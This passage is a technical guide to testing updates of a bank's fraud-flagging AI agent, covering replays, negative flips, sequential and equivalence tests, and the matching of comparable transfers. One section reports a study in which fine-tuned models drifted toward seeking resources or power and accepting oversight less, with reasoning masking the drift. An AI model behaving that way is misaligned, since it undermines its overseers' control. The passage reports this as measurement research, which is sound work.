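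*Chronicle* (2026) lets a developer choose which steps to rerun and which to answer from the record. The bank would rerun the model and reuse the tool results from March. The software also checks how many times the agent calls each recorded step, which can reveal that a new version makes an extra lookup. If the record has no answer to that lookup, the bank should count the case separately instead of dropping it. The new version behaves differently from the old one in these cases, so dropping them could hide many flips.

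Freezing the tools doesn't remove what a newer model learned in training. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) calls this parametric look-ahead bias. When asked to predict share prices for 2018, a model trained in 2024 may partly rely on remembering how they moved. Li, Wang and Ma developed a method that weakens the influence of remembered outcomes and tested it on five models and the shares of five large companies. For the most affected model, the average correction to its returns in the historical period was −67.1%.

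*DatedGPT* (2026) compares models whose training data end at different dates. Given the same old headlines, a model that had seen later data chose better investments than models that hadn't. Its portfolio returned an average of 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), compared with 28.3 for the others. A second family of models showed a similar gain, and a third showed none.

A public model's training data is unlikely to include the bank's private transfers, but it may include reports of the frauds behind them. Suppose newspapers reported the payment-company fraud that investigators discovered in July. A model trained in the autumn could then flag June's payments to the company using information that nobody could have had in June. The risk is more direct if the bank trains a model on its own investigators' findings, so the bank must keep the test cases out of that training data.

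Some researchers withhold names and dates from old cases, according to *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents. This wouldn't suit the bank well, because its agent needs the payee's name to check the sanctions list. The bank could instead compare the new version's advantage on transfers from before and after its training data ends. If the advantage disappears on the later transfers, memory is a likely explanation, though the kinds of fraud may also have changed. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests whether a model has memorised an outcome and, separately, whether that memory affects its forecast.

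Using fresh cases avoids the problem. For high-risk uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a shadow deployment, in which the new system runs alongside the existing one and nobody acts on its outputs at first. The bank would record the new version's decision on each live transfer before anyone knew the outcome. But it would have to wait for enough cases and have someone investigate the transfers that only the new version flagged.

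### Counting the decisions that got worse

Suppose the bank knows the right decision for 1,000 recorded transfers, and the old version got 900 of them right. The new version gets 45 of those 900 wrong but corrects 60 of the old version's 100 mistakes.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| **Old version wrong** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
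| **Total** | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%. The 45 cases that went from right to wrong are called negative flips, and the 60 that went the other way are positive flips. The negative flip rate is 45 / 1,000 = 4.5% if the bank divides by all cases, or 45 / 900 = 5% if it divides by the cases the old version got right. Researchers use both denominators. The two rates are close here because the old version was usually right, but if it had been right only half the time, the second rate would be twice the first.

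In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate for image recognition, which is the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. They found that two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting points, each got 78.3% of images right but gave different answers on 10.4%. A new version can therefore make new mistakes even if its overall accuracy is unchanged.

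They also compared the negative flip rate with the rate expected if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated. In the bank's example, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.085 = 7.65%. The actual rate of 4.5% is 59% of that, so the versions tend to fail on the same transfers.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to language models and reduced negative flips by up to 40% through extra training. They also counted changes from one wrong answer to another, which the usual rate misses. This can't happen with an agent that only flags or clears, but it could if the agent could also ask the customer for more information.

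Some negative flips are noise. In the earlier example, an unchanged agent decides 160 of 1,000 transfers as if by coin toss, so two runs differ on about 80 of them, and about 40 of those go from right to wrong. If the bank's old version behaved like this, 45 negative flips would be only slightly more than the number expected from running the old version twice.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tried to separate real change from noise by asking old and new versions of two small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose by only 2.8 percentage points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but the new version did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254.

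The test for "reliably" was too lenient, though. It used one noise level for all questions, including the many that a model always got right or always got wrong, so it counted a change of two right answers in ten as reliable. An unchanged model that answers a question correctly half the time would show a change that large in about half of comparisons. But 84% of the reported changes were at least four answers in ten, so the finding of large changes in opposite directions probably holds.

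For an update of Llama 3, Cacioli also compared the ten-run results with single runs at temperature zero. Of the 329 questions that flipped between the single runs, 83 (25%) showed no reliable change over ten runs. The single runs also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 reliable changes. The paper's abstract says that single runs wrongly flagged 25% of unchanged questions, but the 83 questions are 25% of the flips and about 5% of the unchanged questions.

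The bank can count negative flips only if it knows the right answer for each transfer. Investigators usually establish this for flagged transfers, but for cleared ones the bank may know only that nobody has complained. Without the right answers, it can count the 105 plain flips but can't tell whether 60 decisions improved and 45 got worse or the reverse.

However, the bank can compare the two versions without knowing the right answer for every transfer. They made the same decision on the other 895 transfers, so on each of those they were either both right or both wrong. If investigators review only the 105 flips, without knowing which version made which decision, the bank can calculate the change in accuracy and the negative flip rate for all cases. To calculate the rate among cases the old version got right, it would also need to know how many of those there were.

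### Predicting which cases will flip

Reviewing flips would take even less work if some signal identified the harmful ones. Sheng and Lu looked for one in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026). They compared old and new versions of several small open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The results for the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 show that the change in accuracy is a poor guide to the number of negative flips. Each rate is a share of the answers the old model got right.

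| Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Negative flips | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 | 29.3% |
| GPQA (hard science) | +4.5 | 61 of 147 | 41.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 | 2.6% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +7.5 | 180 of 3,437 | 5.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 | 15 of 125 | 12.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.8 | 40 of 296 | 13.5% |

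The MMLU-Pro rate would be 12.2% instead of 29.3% if it were calculated as a share of all 3,000 questions. The GPQA rate is high partly because the models did little better than guessing, and a lucky guess often doesn't repeat.

Sheng and Lu tested signals from a single model, such as its confidence in its answer, and signals that compare the two versions, such as how much higher the probability the new model assigns to its own answer is than the probability the old model assigns to that answer. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a random negative flip above a random case that didn't flip, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

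The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. On harder mathematics and programming, adding a comparison between versions often helped. No signal was best for every task and every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single signal.

These scores cover only questions the old model had answered correctly, which a bank usually can't identify in advance. On all MMLU-Pro questions, the score for confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence suggests the new model is wrong, but the old model may have been wrong too, so sending the question back to it might not help.

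Sheng and Lu also tried routing the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. In three examples, the better signal caught 29% to 40% of the negative flips. Only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or three of HumanEval's 164 problems. They picked the signals after seeing the results, so a bank that chooses its signal in advance can't count on doing this well.

Most of these signals also require access to a model's internal numbers, which a bank that rents a model rarely has. The bank could instead run both versions on live transfers for a few weeks and send every disagreement to an investigator. This would double the cost of running the agent, but it would catch every negative flip that occurred in those runs.

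### Stopping when the evidence is clear

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that a single trial of a complex task on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so testing 50 tasks 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The sequential probability ratio test reduces this cost by checking the evidence after every trial and stopping once it is strong enough.

Suppose the bank will accept a new version that is right on at least 90% of cases and wants to reject one that is right on 80% or fewer. It tolerates a 5% chance of rejecting a good version and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one. The test works as follows:

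1. Set the lower limit at ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25 and the upper limit at ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89. Start the score at zero.
2. Draw a recorded case at random whose right answer is known, and have the new version decide it.
3. If the decision is right, add ln(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.118 to the score. If it is wrong, add ln(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.693.
4. Accept the new version if the score falls to −2.25 or below, and reject it if the score reaches 2.89 or above. Otherwise, draw another case.

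Each decision adds to the score the logarithm of how many times likelier that result is from an agent that is right 80% of the time than from one that is right 90% of the time. A wrong decision moves the score further than a right one because the worse agent is twice as likely to make it. Twenty right decisions in a row are enough to accept the new version, and five wrong ones in a row to reject it.

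The test needs about 54 cases on average if the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a test whose size is fixed in advance. (Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 for the 80% agent, but the paper's formula gives about 54.) If the true rate is 85%, the average rises to nearly 80.

The limits account for repeated checking, unlike an ordinary significance test. If the bank calculated a p-value after every case and stopped as soon as it fell below 0.05, each check would add another chance of a false alarm. The bank must also draw the cases in random order. If the first 20 were all easy salary payments, it might accept a version that fails on foreign transfers.

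AgentAssay returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. In its simplest form, it calculates a 95% confidence interval for the share of successful runs and compares it with a required minimum. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a minimum of 85%, a result of 45 successes in 50 runs is inconclusive because the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the agent passes because the interval starts just above 85%.

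The tool's author also ran its evaluation, which used five models and 7,605 trials and cost $227. A fixed test of 100 trials cost 29 cents on average, while the sequential test stopped after 22 trials and cost 6 cents, a saving of 78%. But the agents succeeded every time, so these figures only show how quickly the test accepts an agent that never fails. The success rate never fell during the evaluation, so it couldn't show whether the test would catch a drop.

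Bhardwaj also reports that a version of the system needed no new trials and cost nothing, because it analysed stored runs. This analysis can't show whether a new version of the agent has become worse, since the store contains no runs of it. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the old version's stored runs can serve as the baseline, but the new version still has to run.

### Why finding no difference doesn't show sameness

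A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the test was too small. If the new version makes no negative flips on 100 transfers that the old version decided correctly, its true negative flip rate could still be almost 3%, since a version with a 3% rate would have about a 5% chance of making none in 100. For a bank that decides a million transfers a month, a 3% rate could mean tens of thousands of new mistakes each month.

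To claim that two versions are equivalent, the bank must first choose a margin, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. It then has to show that the real difference is probably smaller. For paired decisions with b negative flips and c positive flips among n cases, the change in accuracy is (c − b) / n, and its standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With 45 negative flips and 60 positive flips, accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.02. The usual equivalence test uses a 90% confidence interval, here 1.5 ± 1.645 × 1.02, or −0.2 to 3.2 points. The bank has therefore shown that the two versions' accuracy is equivalent within 5 points, but not within 2. Because the interval includes zero, it hasn't shown that the new version is more accurate.

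If the bank had tested only 100 transfers and found the same proportions, the interval would run from −3.8 to 6.8 points. The bank still wouldn't have found a difference, but it could no longer claim equivalence within 5 points.

AgentAssay's rule for comparing two versions falls short of an equivalence test. It passes a new version if the difference isn't statistically significant and the test was large enough to detect a chosen drop in performance with, say, 90% probability. If the chosen drop is 10 points, a version could pass after an observed drop of 5, even though the confidence interval around that result would still include 10.

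Two versions with equivalent accuracy can also make different decisions, as they did on 105 of the 1,000 transfers. The bank should therefore set a separate limit for negative flips. There were 45 among the 900 cases the old version got right, so the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 6.3%.

### Testing the test with a known change

A finding of no change is more convincing if the same test has already detected a change of known size. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026) applied this idea to a model's general tendencies. The questions tested whether a model seeks more resources or power than its task needs, accepts being stopped or modified, and refuses harmful requests. Another model judged the answers, and the score was the percentage it judged acceptable.

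Kaplan first compared each model with itself by asking every question twice. Across 40 set-ups, the two scores for seeking resources or power typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval wrongly indicated a change in two of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

To change the models by known amounts, Kaplan then trained copies of two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers, because any training can change a model.

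One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before answering. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in its score for not seeking extra resources or power.

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers looked equivalent to the reference copy within 3 points. With reasoning off, it scored 30 points lower. Measurements of its internal activity also showed that training had changed it substantially. In another experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) reduced the drop from 21 points to 5.

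The equivalence result was therefore true only for the setting in which Kaplan obtained it. Reasoning costs money, so the bank or its provider may shorten it later. The bank should test the new version with reasoning off and with reasoning at any length it might use.

An overall score can also hide changes in individual tendencies. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, the fully harmful training lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But the scores for not seeking resources or power and for accepting oversight fell by about 18 and 16 points, respectively, although the second result was borderline. Because picking the largest of several results tends to exaggerate it, Kaplan wrote new questions for these two tendencies before the main experiments. With the new questions, the first score fell by 12 points.

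The same could happen at the bank if the 45 negative flips were all payments to one country. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 gained in economics, law and psychology but lost in physics, while Qwen 3 lost in law. The bank should therefore test each kind of transfer separately and correct for the number of tests. Without a correction, testing ten kinds at the 5% level would give about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. AgentAssay uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.05 / 10, the next smallest with 0.05 / 9, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

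The smallest change that such a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. This was about 3 points for seeking resources or power in Kaplan's reasoning model, and 6.5 to 11 points in the noisier set-ups. For the bank's 1,000 transfers, it is about 2.9 points, so the trial would usually miss a real improvement of 1.5 points. Using more cases helps, but 20 transfers by one customer provide less information than 20 by different customers. For the same reason, Kaplan asked each question about resources, power or oversight in six wordings but treated the six answers as one group when calculating the uncertainty.

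He tested only two small models and changes he made deliberately, not updates by providers. He also chose the equivalence margins after running the experiments, so the bank can't use his figures, though it can use his method. For example, it could write a faulty version of the agent that ignores the payee's country, substitute that version's decisions in 2%, 5% and 10% of the replayed transfers, and see how large the share must be before the comparison detects the fault.

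## Deciding which past cases are comparable

A replay shows whether an agent makes the same decision when given the same transfer again, but customers compare themselves with other customers. The two retired customers who sent nearly the same sum abroad, one in March and one in April, would want to know why the bank held up only one of the payments. To explain this, the bank has to compare decisions on different transfers, so it must first decide which transfers are alike. If it chooses poorly, an agent that has become more lenient can appear to have become stricter.

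### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose the bank sorts transfers into low-risk and high-risk by fixed written rules about the amount, the payee and the customer's history. In two successive weeks it sees the following:

| | Week 1: transfers | Week 1: flagged | Week 2: transfers | Week 2: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | 900 | 18 (2%) | 800 | 8 (1%) |
| **High risk** | 100 | 80 (80%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
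| **Total** | 1,000 | 98 (9.8%) | 1,000 | 128 (12.8%) |

The overall flag rate rose by three percentage points, although the agent flagged a smaller share of both high-risk and low-risk transfers. The rate rose because week 2 had twice as many high-risk transfers, which the agent still flags far more often than low-risk ones.

The standardised flag rate removes the effect of the case mix. It is the flag rate a period would have had if its case mix had been that of a reference period. With week 1 as the reference, the bank multiplies each group's flag rate in week 2 by the group's share of transfers in week 1, and adds the results:

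0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.069

If week 2 had had the same mix of high-risk and low-risk transfers as week 1, the agent would have flagged 6.9% of them, down from 9.8% in week 1. Instead, the rate rose 3.0 points to 12.8%. Changed decisions lowered the rate by 2.9 points (9.8 − 6.9), with 2.0 points from the high-risk group and 0.9 from the low-risk group. The changed mix raised it by 5.9 points (12.8 − 6.9).

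The sizes of the two parts depend on the reference week. If week 1's flag rates are applied to week 2's mix, the agent would have flagged 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 17.6% of transfers. Changed decisions then account for 12.8 − 17.6 = −4.8 points and the mix for 17.6 − 9.8 = +7.8. The fall due to changed decisions is larger with this method because the agent's flag rate dropped most for high-risk transfers, which were more common in week 2. Either split is valid, but the bank should choose one reference period and keep to it.

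Chance could also produce a difference. If w is a group's share in the reference week, r₁ and r₂ its flag rates, and n₁ and n₂ its numbers of transfers, the part due to decisions has the variance

Σ w² × [r₁(1 − r₁) / n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂) / n₂]

For the two weeks, the square root of this is 0.75 points. The 95% confidence interval for the fall of 2.9 points runs from 1.4 to 4.4, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

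*The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) gives two conditions for trusting a weighted average of group differences. Each group must contain cases from both periods, and within a group, the cases from the two periods must not differ in any other way that affects the result. The second condition is harder to meet. For example, if the high-risk transfers in week 2 were milder than those in week 1, an unchanged agent might have flagged fewer of them.

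### Matching on what came before the decision

The bank should match transfers on facts that it had before the agent decided and that ought to affect the decision, and never on anything the agent produced. Medical researchers follow a similar rule when they compare treated and untreated patients. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010), a review of such comparisons, advises them to ignore outcomes when choosing whom to compare and to leave out any variable that the treatment may have affected. For the bank, the flag is the outcome and the later period corresponds to the treatment.

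Some facts depend on the agent even though they look independent of it:

- **Earlier flags on the account.** These are the agent's own past decisions. If it has begun to flag a customer too often, matching on this number would compare her with other customers it flags too often.
- **What the agent looked up.** April's version might skip the customer profile on many transfers. The bank should match on what the profile contained when the transfer arrived, whether or not the agent read it.
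- **What an investigator found afterwards.** Investigators mostly examine transfers that the agent flagged, so matching on their findings would bring the flag back in.

Matching only on easily available variables also tends to fail. Stuart reports generally poor results for studies that used a few convenient variables, such as demographic ones. The bank would be doing the same if it matched on the customer's age and the amount, because every transfer has them, and ignored whether the customer had paid this payee before.

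A fact that should be irrelevant can still affect the agent's decisions. Suppose an unchanged agent flags every payee with a hyphen in the name, and the share of such payees rises from 5% in March to 15% in April. If the bank matches cases only on relevant facts, it will find that the agent flagged April's customers more often than comparable customers in March. That finding is correct, and April's customers have a fair complaint, even though the agent hasn't changed. If the bank then matches on hyphens too, the difference disappears, which shows that hyphens caused it. If the bank had matched on hyphens from the start, it would have found nothing wrong.

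### Why the agent can't define its own risk groups

Many agents give each case a risk score along with a decision, but using that score to group cases can hide a change in the agent's decisions, because its scoring may also change. Suppose the bank calls a transfer high-risk if the agent scores it above 70, and replays the same 1,000 transfers in March and April. In March, the agent scores 100 of them above 70. By April, it has begun to give lower scores, and 50 of those 100 no longer score above 70. The agent treats those 50 like any other low-risk transfer.

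| | March: flagged | April: flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups from the agent's score each month** | | |
| High risk | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Low risk | 18 of 900 (2%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |
| **Groups fixed in March** | | |
| High risk | 80 of 100 (80%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |
| Low risk | 18 of 900 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |

The transfers were the same in both months, but by the second month the agent had stopped flagging about half of the risky ones. Its score for them had drifted, which moved them out of the group the bank was checking. When the bank groups transfers by the agent's current score, the flag rates are exactly the same in both months, and the standardised rate stays at 9.8%. The bank would therefore wrongly attribute the whole fall in the overall rate, from 9.8% to 5.9%, to a milder case mix.

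A score from an outside supplier doesn't depend on the agent, but the supplier may revise it. The bank should therefore use the same version of the score for both periods, calculated only from the information available when each transfer arrived.

Matching cases on the agent's stated belief about risk does show whether its threshold for acting has moved. If an agent flagged transfers in March when it put the chance of fraud above 60%, but in April flags them only above 70%, it has become more tolerant of risk. In the earlier example, the threshold stayed the same and the agent's view of the transfers changed.

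In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models three tasks: steering a drone in wind, ranking patients by urgency, and investing money. Each model first rated how risky the situation was and then chose an action. When a model gave similar risk ratings, it made its most common choice 80.3% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the model. In the drone task, Qwen3-Max always made the same choice at similar ratings, but when it faced identical conditions, the standard deviation of its ratings was about half their mean. Comparing only cases with similar ratings would therefore make this model look perfectly consistent and hide the variation in its ratings.

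### Exact groups and nearest neighbours

The two risk groups are coarse, and two high-risk transfers may have little in common. The most direct way to be stricter is to compare only transfers that agree exactly on every relevant fact, but matches soon become rare as the number of facts grows. Six facts with five possible values each make 5⁶ = 15,625 groups, so most of 1,000 transfers would have no match. Stuart cites a 1947 study that began with 671 people in one group and 523 in the other, and found only 23 pairs that matched on all six categories.

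Wider bands produce more matches. Stuart reports that five bands are usually enough to remove at least 90% of the bias from a single numerical fact, such as the amount. But a band from 4,000 to 8,000 euros groups a payment of 4,001 euros with one of 7,999 and separates it from one of 3,999. That separation is arbitrary unless the bank's policy treats payments above 4,000 euros differently, so the bank should set the edges of its bands at the thresholds in its policy.

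The alternative is to measure how far apart two transfers are and pair each new one with its nearest past neighbour. Transfers mix numbers with categories, and Gower's similarity, which *Metric-Free Individual Fairness with Cooperative Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses to find similar people, can handle both. Each fact contributes a value between 0 and 1, and the similarity is their average. A category contributes 1 if the two cases agree and 0 if they don't. A number contributes

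1 − |difference| / range

where the range is the gap between the largest and smallest values in the data. Suppose the two retired customers sent 4,800 and 4,700 euros, in data where amounts span 50,000 euros. The amount contributes 0.998. If they had held their accounts for 30 and 27 years, and account ages span 50 years, the account age contributes 0.94. Both paid a new payee in the same country, which adds two values of 1, and the average is 0.98.

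One extreme transfer can make very different amounts look similar under this measure. If the data include a payment of a million euros, amounts of 4,800 and 48,000 still score about 0.96 for similarity. Taking the logarithm of the amount first reduces the problem. Trivial facts can also outweigh a decisive one. With ten equally weighted facts, two transfers that differ only in whether another bank has reported the payee have a similarity of 0.9. It is safer to require exact agreement on decisive facts and use the distance only for the rest. Stuart also describes this combination.

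Mahalanobis distance is a common alternative for numerical facts. It divides the difference between two cases on each fact by how much that fact normally varies. It also adjusts for facts that rise and fall together, so that a customer's income and balance don't count twice. According to Stuart, it works well with fewer than about eight facts, but less well with many facts or very uneven distributions.

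Every transfer has a nearest neighbour, however distant, so the bank also needs a maximum distance. A loose limit pairs transfers that differ in ways that matter, but tightening it leaves more transfers without a match. Comparing each transfer with five past ones instead of one makes the result less dependent on a single unusual decision, although the fifth neighbour is less similar than the first. If the bank may use each past transfer only once, the order of matching also matters, because the best counterparts go to the transfers matched first. Allowing reuse avoids this. But if 1,000 new transfers all match the same 50 old ones, the bank has far less evidence than 1,000 separate pairs would provide.

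Well-matched pairs will still disagree sometimes, even if nothing has changed. The bank can measure how often by using the same method to pair March transfers with other March transfers, and April transfers with other April transfers. It can then subtract the average of these two disagreement rates from the rate between months, the same subtraction that separates change from noise in repeated runs. If the agent's flag rate for a kind of transfer was m₁ in March and m₂ in April, the result is (m₁ − m₂)². For the high-risk transfers whose flag rate fell from 80% to 60%, 44% of random pairs from different weeks would get different decisions. But 32% of pairs within week 1 and 48% within week 2 would also differ, an average of 40%, so only 4 percentage points come from the change.

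This comparison can't detect changes that cancel out within a group, because the group's flag rate stays the same. Detecting those changes requires a replay.

### Scoring each case against its neighbours

Zemel, Wu and colleagues turned the nearest-neighbour idea into a single number in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013). Their consistency score compares each decision with those on the k most similar cases. Let yᵢ be 1 if the agent flagged transfer i and 0 if it cleared it. In the form that software now uses, the score for n transfers is

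1 − (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − average y of the k nearest neighbours|

To check consistency over time, the bank would compare each April transfer with its nearest neighbours from March. If the agent flagged a transfer in April but had flagged only two of its five neighbours, the gap is |1 − 0.4| = 0.6. For yes-or-no decisions, the gap is the share of neighbours that got the other decision.

The formula printed in 2013 doesn't work as intended, because it adds up the neighbours' decisions instead of averaging them and then divides the total by n × k. With five neighbours, an agent that flagged every transfer would have a gap of |1 − 5| = 4 each time and score 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, even though it treated everyone alike. An agent that cleared every transfer would score 1. Older documentation for AIF360, a software package of fairness measures, repeats the printed formula. The current version averages the neighbours'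 decisions and uses five neighbours by default. A bank that compares scores from different programs should check which formula each one uses.

The score rises when flags are rare, as raw agreement does. An agent that flagged 1% of transfers at random would score about 0.98, so a score of 0.95 is little evidence of consistency on its own.

*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) repeats a warning by Waller and colleagues that averaging can hide individual cases. If each transfer has 20 neighbours, a score of 0.95 could mean that every transfer got the opposite decision from one of its neighbours, or that 5% of transfers got the opposite decision from all 20. The bank should therefore look at how much each transfer's decision differs from its neighbours' as well as at the average, starting with the largest differences.

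*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) studies a version of the score that counts closer neighbours more heavily and ignores those beyond a maximum distance. A case with no neighbours inside the limit is compared only with itself, so its gap is zero and it looks perfectly consistent. If 300 of the bank's 1,000 transfers have no neighbours and the other 700 have an average gap of 0.10, the score is 0.93 for all 1,000 but 0.90 for the 700 that the bank could compare. Tightening the limit would isolate more transfers and could raise the score further. The paper therefore reports how many cases have neighbours and gives separate results for them.

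They also point out that a case's score depends on which cases it is compared with. If the bank adds February's transfers to March's, an April customer may get new neighbours and a new score, even though nobody changed the decision about her. The bank needs a fixed reference set to track scores over time.

If the bank scores probabilities instead of decisions, averaging can also hide inconsistency. For example, the agent might flag a transfer in 50% of repeated runs, and its two neighbours in 10% and 90%. The neighbours average 50%, so the gap is zero even though the agent treats the three customers very differently.

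### Propensity scores

With many relevant facts, close matches on all of them may be impossible to find. Rosenbaum and Rubin showed that a single number, the propensity score, can often replace them. The score, e(x), is the probability that a case with facts x received the treatment. For the bank, it is the probability that a transfer with those facts comes from the later period. To estimate it, the bank would pool the transfers from both periods and fit a model, often a logistic regression, that predicts the period from the facts without using the agent's decisions.

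In the two-week example, 200 of the 300 high-risk transfers came from week 2, so their score is 0.67. For low-risk transfers it is 800 / 1,700 = 0.47. To make week 2 resemble week 1, the bank gives each transfer from week 2 the weight (1 − e) / e, which is 0.5 for a high-risk transfer and 1.125 for a low-risk one. The weighted number of flags is

120 × 0.5 + 8 × 1.125 = 69

out of a weighted total of 1,000, or 6.9%. This is the standardised flag rate again. With two groups the score adds nothing, but the same weighting also works with dozens of facts that would be hopeless to cross-tabulate.

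Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that among cases with the same score, the facts have the same distribution in both periods. This makes the groups comparable, but not the individual cases. Suppose the agent handled 20 large payments to new payees abroad in March and 60 in April, along with 10 student rent payments in March and 30 in April. Both kinds have a score of 0.75. Large payments make up two thirds of these transfers in each month, so the two months' flag rates can be compared fairly. But a program that pairs transfers by score could match a student's rent payment in March with a large foreign payment in April, and a difference between those two decisions would not show that the agent was inconsistent.

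*Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching* (King and Nielsen, 2019) shows that pairing cases by propensity score can make the groups less alike than they were before. Matching on propensity scores resembles an experiment that assigns each person to a group by coin toss. Matching on the facts themselves resembles one that first pairs similar people and then tosses a coin within each pair, which leaves fewer differences to chance. The problem is worst when the two periods are already similar. If March and April have the same mix of cases, every transfer has a score near 0.5, so almost any pair looks like a good match. Dropping the transfers left without a partner then removes cases more or less at random, which on average increases the imbalance.

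King and Nielsen's criticism applies to matching on propensity scores, not necessarily to weighting or grouping by them. The bank can reasonably use the scores to compare flag rates between months, but it shouldn't use them to tell a customer that someone else's transfer was just like hers.

After any kind of matching, the bank should check whether the facts are balanced. A common measure is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation. If matched transfers averaged 2,000 euros in March and 2,300 in April, with a standard deviation of 1,500, the difference is 0.2. Stuart says that further statistical adjustment can be trusted when this difference is below 0.25, and that the ratio of the two variances should lie between 0.5 and 2. A significance test is a poor substitute, because discarding cases makes any difference less significant without making the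 groups more alike. Averages can also hide the most important fact, so if the policy changes at 4,000 euros, the bank should compare the share of transfers above that amount.

### Comparing the text of cases

Much of what the agent reads may be text, such as the customer's message or a note from a phone call. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists, a and b, is the cosine similarity:

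(Σ aᵢ bᵢ) / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the lists of numbers representing two cases point in the same direction. A bank could use it to find past cases that resemble a new one even if the customers used different words.

Two texts can agree on nearly everything and still differ in the one decisive fact. One note might read, "Customer phoned from her registered number and confirmed that she made this payment," and another, "Customer phoned from her registered number and denied that she made this payment." An embedding model may well place these notes close together because they share a subject and nearly all their words. The agent should clear the first transfer and flag the second, but a check based on embeddings could report this as inconsistent treatment. A stricter similarity threshold may not help, since it could exclude notes with harmless differences in wording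 before it separates these two.

The bank can use embeddings to find candidate cases and then keep only those that match exactly on a list of decisive facts, such as whether the customer confirmed the payment. If it uses a language model to extract those facts from the text, that model should not be the agent under test, and the same version should process both periods. The embedding model should also stay the same, because a new version could give every transfer different neighbours.

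When the bank matches cases by their text, it should use only the text that arrived with each case. An agent's written explanation of a March decision may describe the payment as "unusual" or "suspicious", so matching on that explanation would group transfers by what the agent thought of them, as matching on its risk score would.

### Missing counterparts and missing facts

Some transfers have no past counterpart. If a payment company opened in April, no transfer in March went to it, and no statistical method can show how the agent would have treated one then. Suppose the bank finds matches for 850 of April's 1,000 transfers, and the agent flagged 9% of the matched transfers in both months. It also flagged 60 of the 150 unmatched ones. The bank can say that the flag rate for familiar kinds of transfer held steady, but not that the agent was consistent in April, because nearly half of its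 flags that month were on transfers the comparison left out.

Stuart notes that leaving out unmatched cases may change which group the results apply to, and suggests describing the excluded cases by one or two simple facts where possible. A reader learns much more from "payments to companies that opened after March" than from "transfers with a distance above 0.05". If the old version of the agent is still available, the bank can replay the unmatched transfers through it. Otherwise, it can ask investigators whether the decisions were right, though this won't show whether they were consistent.

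Missing facts are a well-known weakness of matching in medicine. A doctor may notice that a patient looks frail and choose a gentler treatment without writing down why. An agent decides only from its input, so a complete decision record contains every fact about the case that could have influenced it. The bank therefore has an advantage over medical researchers, but only if the record is complete and the matching uses all the relevant parts of it. Facts that the agent never saw can't explain why it treated two customers differently, though they may show that the customers deserved different treatment.

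If the record has gaps, the bank can work out how large an effect a missing fact would need to have. Suppose the software didn't save notes from phone calls, and the flag rate for a group of matched transfers fell from 80% to 60%. Suppose also that the agent flags 80% of these transfers if the customer hasn't phoned, but only 20% if she has. If nobody phoned in March, an unchanged agent would produce the fall if the share of callers in April were s, where

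0.80 − 0.60 × s = 0.60

This gives s = 1/3. The bank can check a sample of phone records to see whether a third of those customers really called.

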